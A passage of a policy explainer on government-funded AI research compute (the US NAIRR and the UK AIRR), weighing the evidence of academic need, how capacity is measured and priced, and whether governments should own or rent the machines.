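# Should Governments Build Public Research Compute?

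## What public research compute is and how the US and UK programmes began

Public research compute is computing power that a government owns, rents or subsidises and grants to researchers free or below cost. Governments began setting up such programmes for artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s, after the largest AI experiments had outgrown the machines universities could afford. The main ones are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) and two European Union schemes: AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with support for users, and Gigafactories, far larger sites that industry is to lead. A government considering such a programme has to decide whether researchers lack computing power, how much to provide, who should own the machines and pay for them, and what work should run on them.

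In AI, "compute" means the processing power used to train, run and study models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform thousands of calculations at once. Programmes usually grant time in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A student who runs eight GPUs for a week uses 1,344 GPU-hours. Isambard-AI, the larger of AIRR's first two machines, has about 5,448 GPUs, so it provides roughly 131,000 GPU-hours a day.

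Engineers measure the speed of a whole machine in FLOPS. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. According to the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a billion people with pocket calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need about 665 years to do what AIRR could do in one second in 2025, at 21 "AI exaFLOPS". That unit counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI training tolerates, so the figure is far higher than it would be for the same machine running a climate simulation.

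A researcher who wins an allocation receives an account and a budget of computing hours rather than money or hardware. The researcher logs in remotely, uploads code and data, and submits jobs to a queue. Each job uses up part of the budget. Most programmes also provide software, datasets, training and staff who help when a job fails. Application routes vary. AIRR has run an open call for AI projects, which closed in July 2026 according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2026), and it opened a separate "Innovator" route in November 2025. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) describes two tracks proposed by the American planners. Federal agencies would hand out a share of the time themselves, and peer reviewers would award the rest, with a lighter process for small start-up projects than for large ones.

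### The proposal for a National Research Cloud

The American programme goes back to a call published in March 2020 by Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, the co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). They had persuaded the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to the President and Congress, but when the pandemic struck they held it back and issued the appeal themselves, in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020). They asked for a government-led task force to set up a "National Research Cloud", which would give academics affordable time on powerful machines, secure access to large government datasets and expert help in using both. They cited Meena, a chatbot that Google had trained with nearly $1.5 million worth of compute, which was more than most academic projects could afford. Etchemendy told Axios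 that the problem was also regional, in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020): "If you're at a college in a state like Kansas, there's no way". In *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, Li put the programme's cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

In October 2021, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) argued more fully that the market would not supply this on its own. Companies pay for research whose results they expect to sell. Basic research often brings benefits decades later, and often to someone else, as radar, the internet and GPS did, so a company that considers only its own return will fund less of it than is good for the country. Universities used to fill that gap with federal money, but the paper argued that they no longer could in AI, because leading experiments had become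 too expensive for them. It cited an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost more than $25 million, while the whole Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University had a yearly budget of $90 million.

Researchers and research topics then followed the computing power into industry. In 2011 new AI PhDs were about as likely to enter industry as academia. A decade later, two-thirds chose industry and fewer than a quarter chose academia. Companies produced 11 of 15 well-known advances between 2012 and 2018 on a list compiled by OpenAI, including all eight from 2015 onwards. The authors feared that research would drift towards advertising and other products and away from work with no immediate buyer, such as audits of commercial systems. They also argued on grounds of fairness that, without help, only elite universities and large companies would take part.

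These figures show that AI research moved into companies, but they are weaker evidence that a shortage of compute caused the move. OpenAI compiled its list to illustrate the importance of computing power, so the list was likely to favour organisations that had the most. The authors also noted that companies paid far more than universities did, and free GPU-hours don't close that gap. One of their starkest comparisons was between $973 million of federal spending on non-defence AI research and $80 billion of research spending by five technology companies, but the second figure covers all research, not only AI.

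In The Hill, several of the Stanford researchers described criticism from two sides. Some sceptics of the technology companies expected a research cloud to enrich those companies, which would sell the government the computing time. Free-market critics opposed a public programme because, they argued, cloud companies could give academics credits. The Stanford group rejected both objections but conceded something to each in its proposal. Ho and colleagues recommended renting from cloud companies at first while testing a publicly owned machine. They also wrote that the scheme would not stop power from concentrating in the technology industry and was no substitute for antitrust law. A public programme differs from company credits in who has control, since a company that donates credits chooses who receives them and when they stop.

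The blueprint disclosed its proposers' interests. Stanford had lobbied Congress for the law that created the task force, and Li later joined it. Stanford HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, some of them likely suppliers. The blueprint stated that no donor took part in the work. These interests are a reason to want evidence of need from people who would not receive the computing time, though they do not refute the argument.

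### The Task Force's plan

Congress enacted the task force law in January 2021. The NAIRR Task Force's twelve members, from universities, government and private organisations, worked for 18 months and published their plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. They estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, less than half the low end of Li's range.

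Nearly all of that, $2.25 billion, was for the resources themselves, mainly machines, with some data, software and training. The Task Force assumed that each set would last six years and that a new set would arrive every two years, which meant spending $750 million three times. The body that ran the system day to day would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluators another $5 million.

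The plan split the work four ways. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, would fund and oversee an independent, non-government operating body. That body would run the web portal, the allocations and the user support, but would not own most of the hardware. A steering committee of senior officials from many agencies would set the direction. Separate resource providers, funded by several agencies, would supply computing, data and training as services. The Task Force considered leaving everything to one agency, which would have made responsibility clearer, but rejected the idea because that agency's own mission would have narrowed the programme. Under the chosen arrangement, the machines depended on Congress voting money to several agencies at once, and any of them could receive too little.

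The Task Force's plan gave access to more groups than the Stanford blueprint. Ho and colleagues had initially limited access to university faculty eligible to lead grants, the students who worked with them, and agencies that contributed data. They excluded companies, citing the more than 31 million small businesses in the United States and the difficulty of deciding which of them do research. Under the Task Force's plan, a start-up or small firm could apply if it already held a federal small-business research grant. The plan also admitted educators and students in their own right, non-profit organisations, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies. Task Force members told Congress that the system could begin operating within 21 months if it had enough money, Federal News Network reported.

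### From pilot to operations centre

Congress did not enact the plan. Instead, NSF launched a pilot in January 2024 under an executive order from President Biden, using computing and other resources from federal agencies and private partners. President Trump later revoked the order, but an NSF spokesman confirmed to FedScoop that the pilot was continuing (*Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*). Bruch (2026), writing for the San Diego Supercomputer Center in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and thousands of "innovators and students". The two totals count different things, and neither measures how much computing each user received.

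The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. It is now being made permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The main step so far came on 1 September 2026, when NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center under the San Diego centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The award of $35 million over five years pays for coordinating the organisations that supply resources, building a single national portal, training users and answering their questions.

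The new centre is the operating body proposed in the 2023 plan, but its budget is about $7 million a year, where the Task Force had asked for $55 million or more. That does not pay for a large machine. The Texas centre will also lead a separate NSF supercomputing facility, which its director expects NAIRR users to rely on, and NSF has linked the new centre to programmes for regional computing hubs and scientific data. But NSF's announcement of the centre gives no figure for hardware and includes nothing comparable to the Task Force's $750 million every two years. A good portal makes scarce machines easier to find and share, but it does not increase the number of GPU-hours available.

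The CREATE AI Act would make NAIRR more secure by establishing it in law. The House Science Committee approved its version, H.R. 2385, by 29 votes to none in June 2026, as MacKenzie reported in *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee* for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that backs the bill. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had reintroduced the Senate version, S.4441, that spring. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the committee's approval as the latest step. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again in the next one. Even if the Act became law, it would not guarantee the computers, because Congress creates programmes and funds them in separate steps.

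### Britain's AI Research Resource

The British government bought machines first. In 2023 the Conservative government announced an AI Research Resource (AIRR), with supercomputers at the universities of Bristol and Cambridge. It also announced an exascale machine at Edinburgh, one able to perform 10^18 high-precision operations a second. The first phase of AIRR paid for Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. It cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

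Labour won the election of July 2024 and within weeks shelved computing projects that it said the previous government had announced without funding. The press reported at the time that they totalled £1.3 billion, with the Edinburgh machine the largest item. The two parties disputed whether the Edinburgh money had ever been allocated. Work on the first two AIRR machines continued. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that in July 2024 Isambard-AI was still being built and Dawn offered early users about 400 chips. By the formal launch in July 2025, he wrote, Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had about 1,024 Intel chips.

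In a reversal the same month, DSIT committed in its *UK Compute Roadmap* to spending more than £1 billion to expand AIRR twentyfold, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, and up to £750 million on a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh. DSIT acknowledged that researchers routinely asked for more time than the public machines had, and that most of those machines would reach the end of their lives within 18 months, which it called a "cliff-edge". It promised to replace one-off awards with multi-year funding and regular renewal. The trade body techUK (2025) welcomed the plan but complained of "inconsistent compute policy" over the previous 12 months, citing the Edinburgh machine as an example.

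In January 2026 ministers committed £36 million to raise AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by the spring (UK government, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). In June the Prime Minister announced a £750 million machine for AIRR, separate from the Edinburgh machine of the same price. It will combine standard AI chips with newer designs specialised for inference, which means running trained models.

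DSIT set out the details in July in its *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to organisations that might house the machine. The first phase should start in early 2028 and the full service in the financial year 2029/30. About £350 million would cover established hardware and the data centre, and £400 million the specialised chips. The machine had no host at that point, and the department stressed that the notice did not commit it to any award. It still listed only Isambard-AI and Dawn as AIRR's current machines, and described Zenith, the Cambridge addition, as capacity it had funded. DSIT had meant to award the first contracts, for new chips, in the summer. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which now has the brief, announced £146.8 million of these contracts in December in *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026).

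Most of the promised expansion therefore falls in the years just before the 2030 deadline, which gives governments time to change their minds again. AIRR's first phase shows that delay is not inevitable. Salmon reports that the consultancy London Economics, which evaluated that phase for the government, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects at 43 universities. The danger is that governments can cancel what they have promised but not yet contracted for. Labour could shelve the Edinburgh machine at little immediate cost because it was still mostly a plan, whereas Isambard-AI was already half-built. In the United States, an executive order could start the pilot quickly, but the next president could revoke it just as quickly.

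Interruptions do more harm to public compute than to a road or a laboratory building because the equipment ages so fast. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking of supercomputers and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, though both were running normally. Under the Task Force's schedule, which keeps three generations of equipment in service at once, one missed purchase would eventually leave the system without a third of its planned investment. But short commitments also have an advantage, because chips improve quickly and a government that signs for ten years may be stuck with the wrong ones. A fixed yearly budget with an open choice of hardware would address both concerns, and the British roadmap, as written, comes close to that. Signed contracts and funding that legislators have already approved are a better guide to what researchers will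 get than the amount announced.

### From wider access to national strength

The reasons governments give for these programmes have changed along with the funding. Competitiveness was a concern from the start. In 2020, Li and Etchemendy warned that scarce compute threatened "America's position on the global stage" and mentioned national security, but they proposed equalising access among colleges across the country. The Task Force put "democratizing" in the title of its report and set four goals: more innovation, a more diverse pool of talent, greater capacity and trustworthy AI. When NSF launched the pilot in January 2024, Arati Prabhakar, the President's science adviser, spoke of benefits for "everyone in America".

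By 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards national leadership. NSF introduced the operations centre as a contribution to "American leadership in science and technology", and the centre's deputy director tied it to the Genesis Mission, the White House's programme for AI in science. NAIRR's stated goals still include trust and security, but a larger and better-trained workforce has replaced a more diverse one, after a period in which NSF cancelled grants that federal investigators considered too focused on diversity. Wider access is still part of the argument. The sponsors of the Senate bill argue for both access and leadership, which is useful because the bill needs votes from both parties. Cory Booker, a Democrat, doesn't want a few large companies alone to shape AI research, while Todd Young, a Republican, says that the country "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China".

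British ministers have moved further, towards what they call sovereign AI, meaning chips, data or models under the country's own control. AIRR is still free to researchers, small firms and public bodies, and ministers still describe it as a way to give these users what only the largest companies have. But the 2025 roadmap listed "sovereign capability" among its aims and guaranteed computing time to the government's Sovereign AI Unit and to the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. A year later DSIT described AIRR as the computing power behind "the Sovereign AI mission". The December 2026 contracts went to three British chip companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. Ministers presented the contracts as a way to create 450 jobs, reindustrialise the country and build "great British tech champions".

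In Britain, the newer aim already affects who gets computing time. Sovereign AI now operates as a government-backed venture fund that gives start-ups AIRR time as well as investment. London Economics found that capacity had met demand during the period it studied, but that demand was already beginning to strain capacity as these further allocations began. Until new machines arrive, university groups cannot use the time that goes to start-ups in the fund's portfolio.

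## Testing the need and setting the size

Whether university groups will miss that time depends on how short of compute they already are. The most obvious evidence is the queue for public machines. ACCESS, the NSF programme that shares out time on American academic supercomputers, reports on its *Impact* page that its AI-related project activity grew 900% between September 2022 and June 2026. But the time is free, so people ask for more of it than they would pay for.

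Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 projects that won computing time between 2015 and 2022 from XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced. The average project asked for 61.5 million units of computing time. Expert reviewers judged that it needed 41.7 million, and it received 35.7 million. The shortfall was 42% of the amount requested, but 14% of the amount reviewers thought necessary. A government that had sized its machines to meet the requests would have bought nearly 50% more capacity than the reviewers thought necessary.

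A queue also doesn't count researchers who never applied. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of these national machines from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying takes time and know-how that smaller colleges often lack, so a full queue shows little about the need at places like the Kansas colleges Etchemendy had in mind.

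### What academics have

For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for a few days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. About 41% said their institution's cluster could not join several machines together for one job, which rules out training larger models. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, meaning that some experiments they wanted to run were too expensive. One professor at a liberal arts college had no cluster, only four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer.

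The survey was small, and its organisers recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. It is also more than two years old. Still, it is one of the few sources on what academics would do with more compute, and most respondents said they would run more compute-intensive experiments if they had the hardware.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested how quickly such hardware could train a language model. The developers of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. On four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, the same training would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of software techniques. The 18-day run would use less than half the GPU time of the original. Some of the apparent shortage of chips therefore reflects a lack of engineering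 skill.

Something similar happened on a larger scale at LIGO, the American observatory that detected gravitational waves. In 2013 its leaders estimated that they needed about $75 million of extra hardware to analyse their data. NSF declined to pay and sent them to XSEDE's specialists instead, and the two teams improved the software enough to finish the analysis without the purchase (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023, *Use of accounting concepts to study research*). Few projects could save that much, but a programme that buys chips and skimps on support staff will waste some of the chips.

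### Whether compute buys influence

Larger studies have looked for a link between the hardware behind a paper and the attention it receives. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They found 5,889 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt, and surveyed 229 authors. The median paper used four GPUs, but a few very large projects raised the mean to 46. Institutions with more processing power tended to produce more-cited papers, while the number of GPUs alone was less closely related to citations.

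That is a correlation, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that well-equipped institutions also have reputations and networks that attract citations. The hardware data are also incomplete, since only about one paper in six stated the number of GPUs used. The researchers were able to compare 140 papers with their authors' own accounts, and 46% of those authors reported using more GPUs than the paper indicated, often because they had left some experiments out. Actual use is probably higher than the published figures.

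Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found a much weaker connection. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research between 2020 and 2025. For the 5,360 that gave both the type and the number of GPUs, they calculated computing capability by multiplying the number of GPUs by each one's top speed. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable hardware data, the top fifth by capability held 84% to 90% of the total each year but received only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for other characteristics, papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than an additional 0.5% of the variation between papers.

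Based on these figures, a government should not expect more GPUs to turn an ordinary paper into an influential one. But the study measures the number of GPUs rather than the time spent on them, so eight GPUs count the same whether a team used them for a day or for three months. Public programmes grant hours of computing time, which the study does not measure. It also compares papers with others on the same topic, so it misses any benefit from compute that lets a researcher move into a more influential topic.

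Neither study can count projects that nobody attempted. A student with four GPUs chooses a question that four GPUs can answer, so the experiment that needed 64 never appears in the conference proceedings. The published record would therefore show modest hardware and respectable citations even if the shortage were severe.

Khandelwal and colleagues use CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text, as an example of the research that can be missed. When CLIP was released, researchers credited its success largely to one feature of the training method. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that they had given that feature too much credit. Academic groups are well placed to run such experiments but often skip them because they would have to train models from scratch.

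### What happened when researchers received more

The ideal way to measure the effect of extra compute would be to allocate it at random. XSEDE unintentionally came fairly close to this. Its reviewers recommended an amount of time for each project based only on merit, without knowing how much was available. Demand exceeded supply throughout the period, so staff used a formula to cut the recommendations to fit. The formula was based only on the size of the recommendation and the share of the project's funding that came from NSF.

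Two similar projects could therefore receive different shares of what they needed because one had applied in a busier quarter. Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field and starting year, adjusting for the recommendation and the NSF share. In simplified form, they estimated

log(papers) = β × (time allocated ÷ time recommended) + adjustments,

where β captures the effect of receiving more of the recommended time. They also checked that the size of the cut had no link with a researcher's seniority, institution or earlier publications.

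An extra 10 percentage points of the recommended time led to about 15% more papers. Researchers also moved towards topics that fewer of their colleagues studied, and their most exploratory papers went further from their own past work. The evidence that they chose newer topics is weaker, since this appeared only in each project's most up-to-date paper and only at a loose standard of statistical significance. Average citations did not change significantly, though each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations.

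The paper is still under revision for *Organization Science*, according to Boudou (2026). McKeon's 2026 dissertation, *Technology commercialization, competition, and the direction of innovation*, reports the same pattern and describes a possible trade-off between exploring new ground and being cited.

The effect on output is surprisingly large. A project that moves from 80% to 90% of its recommended time gets 12.5% more computing, and on this estimate it produces 15% more papers. Large simulations may need a minimum amount of time to be worth running, which would make even small cuts harmful. But Boudou and McKeon counted papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A researcher with a generous allocation might have done more work on XSEDE and less elsewhere, in which case the true gain is smaller.

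The result may also not carry over to AI. Materials science and biophysics had the most projects, and much of their work was simulation that could run only on a large shared machine. An AI researcher who gets less time can often study a smaller model, adapt an existing one or pay a company for access to one, which should soften the effect of a cut. Every project in the sample had also already won some computing time, so the study cannot show how a first allocation affects a researcher who has none, the case that matters most for widening access.

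Stewart and colleagues calculated that XSEDE delivered between $1.87 and $3.24 of value for every dollar it spent. They priced its services, such as training, user support and the management of allocations, at what similar services would cost elsewhere. For the lower estimate, they valued supercomputer training at the hourly price of a course in Microsoft Excel. The ratios suggest that XSEDE ran its support operation efficiently, but they leave out the value of discoveries and the cost of the supercomputers, which NSF funded separately. Several of the authors had led or worked for XSEDE.

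Many of the same people later tried to estimate what the results were worth. Snapp-Childs, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Return on Investment for Cyberinfrastructure*, estimated that work done with XSEDE and its machines between 2016 and 2022 was worth $4.7 billion to $22.7 billion, against federal costs of about $0.3 billion. They could not determine how much of that value would have existed without XSEDE. At the lower estimate, XSEDE would break even if about 6% of the value depended on it, which is plausible but unproven. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025) found positive returns for universities that invested in computing and staff, although the pattern varied between institutions. Some of one university's return may come from grants that another would otherwise have won, so the national return could be smaller.

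Overall, the evidence suggests that academics need more compute, especially for experiments somewhat larger than a university department can run, but it does not show how many chips a government should buy.

### What the machines can deliver

Governments usually announce a machine's top speed, which is a poor guide to what researchers receive. In 2024 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, calculated that the six resources in the initial NAIRR pilot had a combined speed of about 3.77 exaFLOPS at half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits and is common in AI training. But most of them were already busy with other science, so CSET multiplied each machine's speed by the time set aside for AI projects, which gave a total of about 3.2 × 10^24 operations. The full system could perform that many in about ten days. The true total was higher, because CSET left out 750,000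 of the roughly 3.3 million hours granted, which were not tied to a particular machine.

One old machine, Summit, supplied 87.5% of the pilot's initial computing speed, and its operators planned to retire it in October 2024. The other resources together supplied less than half an exaFLOPS, though the pilot added more later. Summit accepted only projects expected to need at least 20% of the system, or about 5,500 GPUs. That rule made sense for a national supercomputer, but it excluded the typical academic with four GPUs.

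Isambard-AI is a better fit for AI work. Each of its 5,448 chips can perform about 0.99 petaFLOPS at half precision, a petaFLOPS being a thousandth of an exaFLOPS, so the whole machine reaches about 5.4 exaFLOPS. No training run sustains that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If the machine achieved 40% of it throughout a year, the sum would be

5.4 × 10^18 operations a second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations.

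According to CSET, training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Isambard-AI could repeat that training run in under four months if nobody else used the machine.

This speed of 5.4 exaFLOPS is about a quarter of the 21 "AI exaFLOPS" that DSIT advertised for AIRR because the two figures are counted differently. The chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and manufacturers often double the figure again for sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros. Together, these doublings turn 5.4 into about 21.6. *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, halves the manufacturer's figure to remove the second doubling. Ministers who compare a British machine with a foreign one need to check that both figures use the same number format and treat sparsity the same way.

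### The distance to the frontier

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, the largest training run it had confirmed by mid-2026. Isambard-AI would need about seven years to match it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which would take Isambard-AI about 14 years. Both figures are outside estimates. Companies could settle them by publishing the compute used for each model, as Ritchie (2026) urged in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*.

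The public share of all AI computing is tiny. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, a standard Nvidia GPU. Isambard-AI, whose chips are about as fast as an H100, amounts to less than 0.03% of that total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was then using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, equivalent to several hundred Isambard-AIs. But the leading AI developers together probably used less than half, which leaves plenty of capacity that a government could in principle rent.

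Budgets show a similar gap. In November 2026 Fortune reported that a securities filing by Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The NAIRR Task Force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, and Britain has promised a little over £1 billion to expand AIRR by 2030. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research capacity, because Anthropic's commitments stretch over many years and include the cost of serving paying customers. But if only 1% of the money went to research, that would still be more than three times what the task force requested.

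Public programmes are also growing more slowly than the industry. AIRR's planned twentyfold expansion between 2025 and 2030 is about 1.8-fold a year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate continued from 2025 to 2030, world capacity would grow almost 400-fold, and AIRR's share would shrink to about a twentieth of its 2025 level. The compute used to train leading language models has grown even faster, at about fivefold a year. Shortages of power, chips or money could slow the industry down, but a government that sets its target as a share of the frontier will probably miss it.

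### How much is enough

Critics can reasonably question whether such small machines are worth buying. They are not worth buying to train a frontier model. Neither Isambard-AI nor the original NAIRR pilot could train one, and spending ten times as much would not keep either competitive for long.

Most academic work doesn't involve training such models. Of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, nearly half were about using trained models, and only 13% were about the initial stage of training. In the study by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 12% of the 2025 language papers with known GPU counts used more than eight GPUs. These figures partly reflect how much compute researchers could get, so they can't prove that academics need no more. But they do show that an amount of compute that is negligible for OpenAI would be a large increase for most university groups.

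Isambard-AI provides about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Divided equally among a thousand projects, that is 48,000 each, enough to run 32 GPUs for two months. Based on the training time that Khandelwal and colleagues measured on H100s, a group could train a model the size of Pythia-1B about 60 times. It could then change one part of the training method at a time and measure the effect, the kind of controlled comparison that took three years to appear for CLIP.

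Falling prices also help researchers with fixed budgets, who can soon use models that only large companies could afford a short time before. Stewart (2026), in the Epoch AI newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling about 13-fold a year.

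But that estimate is for the price of getting answers from a finished model, and the cost of training experiments may not fall as fast. Cheaper models also weaken part of the case for public machines. If a project only needs answers from a model, a small grant to buy access may serve it better than an allocation on a supercomputer. Public compute is more useful to researchers who need to train models, alter them or examine their inner workings.

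An equal division would not suit everyone. A programme could instead cut every project from 100% to 90% of its recommended time and use the time saved to admit 11% more projects. Boudou and McKeon's estimate from the XSEDE results implies that the total number of papers would then fall by only about 3%, provided the new projects were as productive as the rest. Deep cuts are riskier, because an experiment that needs 64 GPUs at once may be impossible with 30.

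A programme can reserve time for a few larger experiments without crowding out the small ones. Lending 512 GPUs to one project for a month would take less than 1% of Isambard-AI's annual GPU hours, and ten such projects would take about 8%. A government could size its next machine by estimating how many projects of each size reviewers would approve and adding up the hours. It would need to repeat this estimate every year or two, because the median hardware used for a language paper became almost 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025.

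## Choosing who owns the machines and who pays

Once a government knows roughly how many GPU-hours it needs, it can supply them in four ways. It can buy machines, borrow or rent time from companies, promise to buy time at a site that private investors will build, or give researchers money to spend with a supplier. Many programmes combine these methods. The choice determines who loses money if demand is lower than expected and who can refuse researchers access.

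### Owning the machines

Taxpayers pay most of the cost of a public machine, such as those in AIRR, before researchers use it, and a public body or university decides who gets time. The main attraction is price. A supercomputer costs almost as much idle as busy, so the cost per hour of use falls as researchers use it more.

Ho and colleagues at Stanford collected cost comparisons from universities. Over five years, Amazon's cloud would have cost 2.7 times as much as Purdue University's own cluster, and Google's 5.5 times as much. Virginia Tech estimated that its own machines cost $15.5 million over five years, against $136.3 million for reserved time at Amazon. For a national system, Ho and colleagues used the Summit supercomputer as the benchmark. Comparable Amazon GPUs in constant use for five years, at a 10% discount, would have cost 7.5 times as much as Summit. Amazon would have had to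 cut its standard price by 88% to match Summit's cost. Even if demand fluctuated dramatically, the cloud would have cost 2.8 times as much.

A simple rule follows. Let r be the cost of the cloud divided by the cost of owning when the machine is always busy. If the cloud bill falls in step with use and the cost of owning stays fixed, owning is cheaper when

share of time in use > 1 ÷ r.

The machine has to be busy only 13% of the time at a ratio of 7.5, and a third of the time at a ratio of 3. A national machine with a queue should easily manage either.

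These ratios date from 2021 or earlier, so a government today would need new quotes, and it might negotiate a better discount than a university can. Running costs can also be large. The facility that housed Summit asked for $225 million in 2021 to operate all its systems, more than Summit's $200 million purchase price. Ho and colleagues warned that their estimate might omit some running costs, but the gap was too wide for moderate errors to reverse.

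Pooling demand across laboratories also helps keep machines busy. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) points out that cloud prices favour businesses that run steady services and can commit to long-term discounts, whereas research has short-term funding and needs computing in bursts. A single laboratory that bought its own cluster would often leave it idle. On a national machine, the scheduler can fill one group's quiet periods with other groups' work.

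When public ownership fails, it is usually because the machines arrive late or have the wrong design. Ho and colleagues expected construction to take about two years after the government chose a contractor. They also doubted that a public centre could match the software researchers knew from commercial clouds, so they wanted a pilot first. According to Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), most federal supercomputers are still poorly suited to cutting-edge AI. Hanna Hajishirzi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the programme that the country needed new public machines and would probably have to subsidise commercial providers as well.

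### Borrowing and renting from companies

Renting machines from a company is quicker. The government pays for the hours researchers use, the company replaces old chips, and either side can renegotiate after a few years. The company carries the risk of idle hardware and charges for that risk. A public agency can still choose the researchers, but the company controls the equipment and tools, and may withdraw a service that an experiment depends on.

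Borrowing computing capacity costs the government even less, and the NAIRR pilot relied on it heavily. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* lists contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners. Microsoft offered $20 million in Azure cloud credits, along with access to models. Nvidia pledged $30 million, including $24 million of computing time. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic gave access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change.

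The two largest pledges came to $50 million for a two-year pilot, one-fifteenth of the $750 million the Task Force had wanted for new resources every two years. The gifts could still be valuable to recipients. In June 2026 Nvidia described giving each team at least four of its DGX servers for a month or more. Each server has eight GPUs, so a team would get at least 32, enough for the medium-sized experiments that many university clusters cannot run.

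The companies gave public-spirited reasons. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) described NAIRR as a way to "equalize the field of AI research" and a longstanding goal of the company. Its author had served on the National Security Commission on AI, which proposed an early version of NAIRR. In Nvidia's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, chief executive Jensen Huang argued that AI would best fulfil its potential if many people had access to it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the House Science Committee that the rising cost of frontier AI made an ambitious NAIRR critical, and that his company had endorsed the CREATE AI Act. OpenAI showed its aims mainly through the topics and colleges it chose to support.

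Critics infer other motives: winning future customers, training students on the company's products and encouraging the government to buy more. Nvidia gave them some support when it said it would also use researchers' experience to refine its technology. Its stated reasons may still be true, because a company can want both wider access and more sales. The terms of a gift are better evidence of its effect than the donor's motives. Several companies chose the subjects they would support. Microsoft later offered up to $3.5 million in credits for scientific problems such as drug discovery, according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. This does little harm when donations supplement a programme's other computing time, but if most of the time were donated, the donors would be setting part of the national research agenda.

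### The AI Now critique

Critics objected to relying on these companies before the pilot began. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, which study the social effects of technology, responded to the Task Force's request for advice with *Democratize AI?*. The paper urged the Task Force to recommend against building shared computing infrastructure at all.

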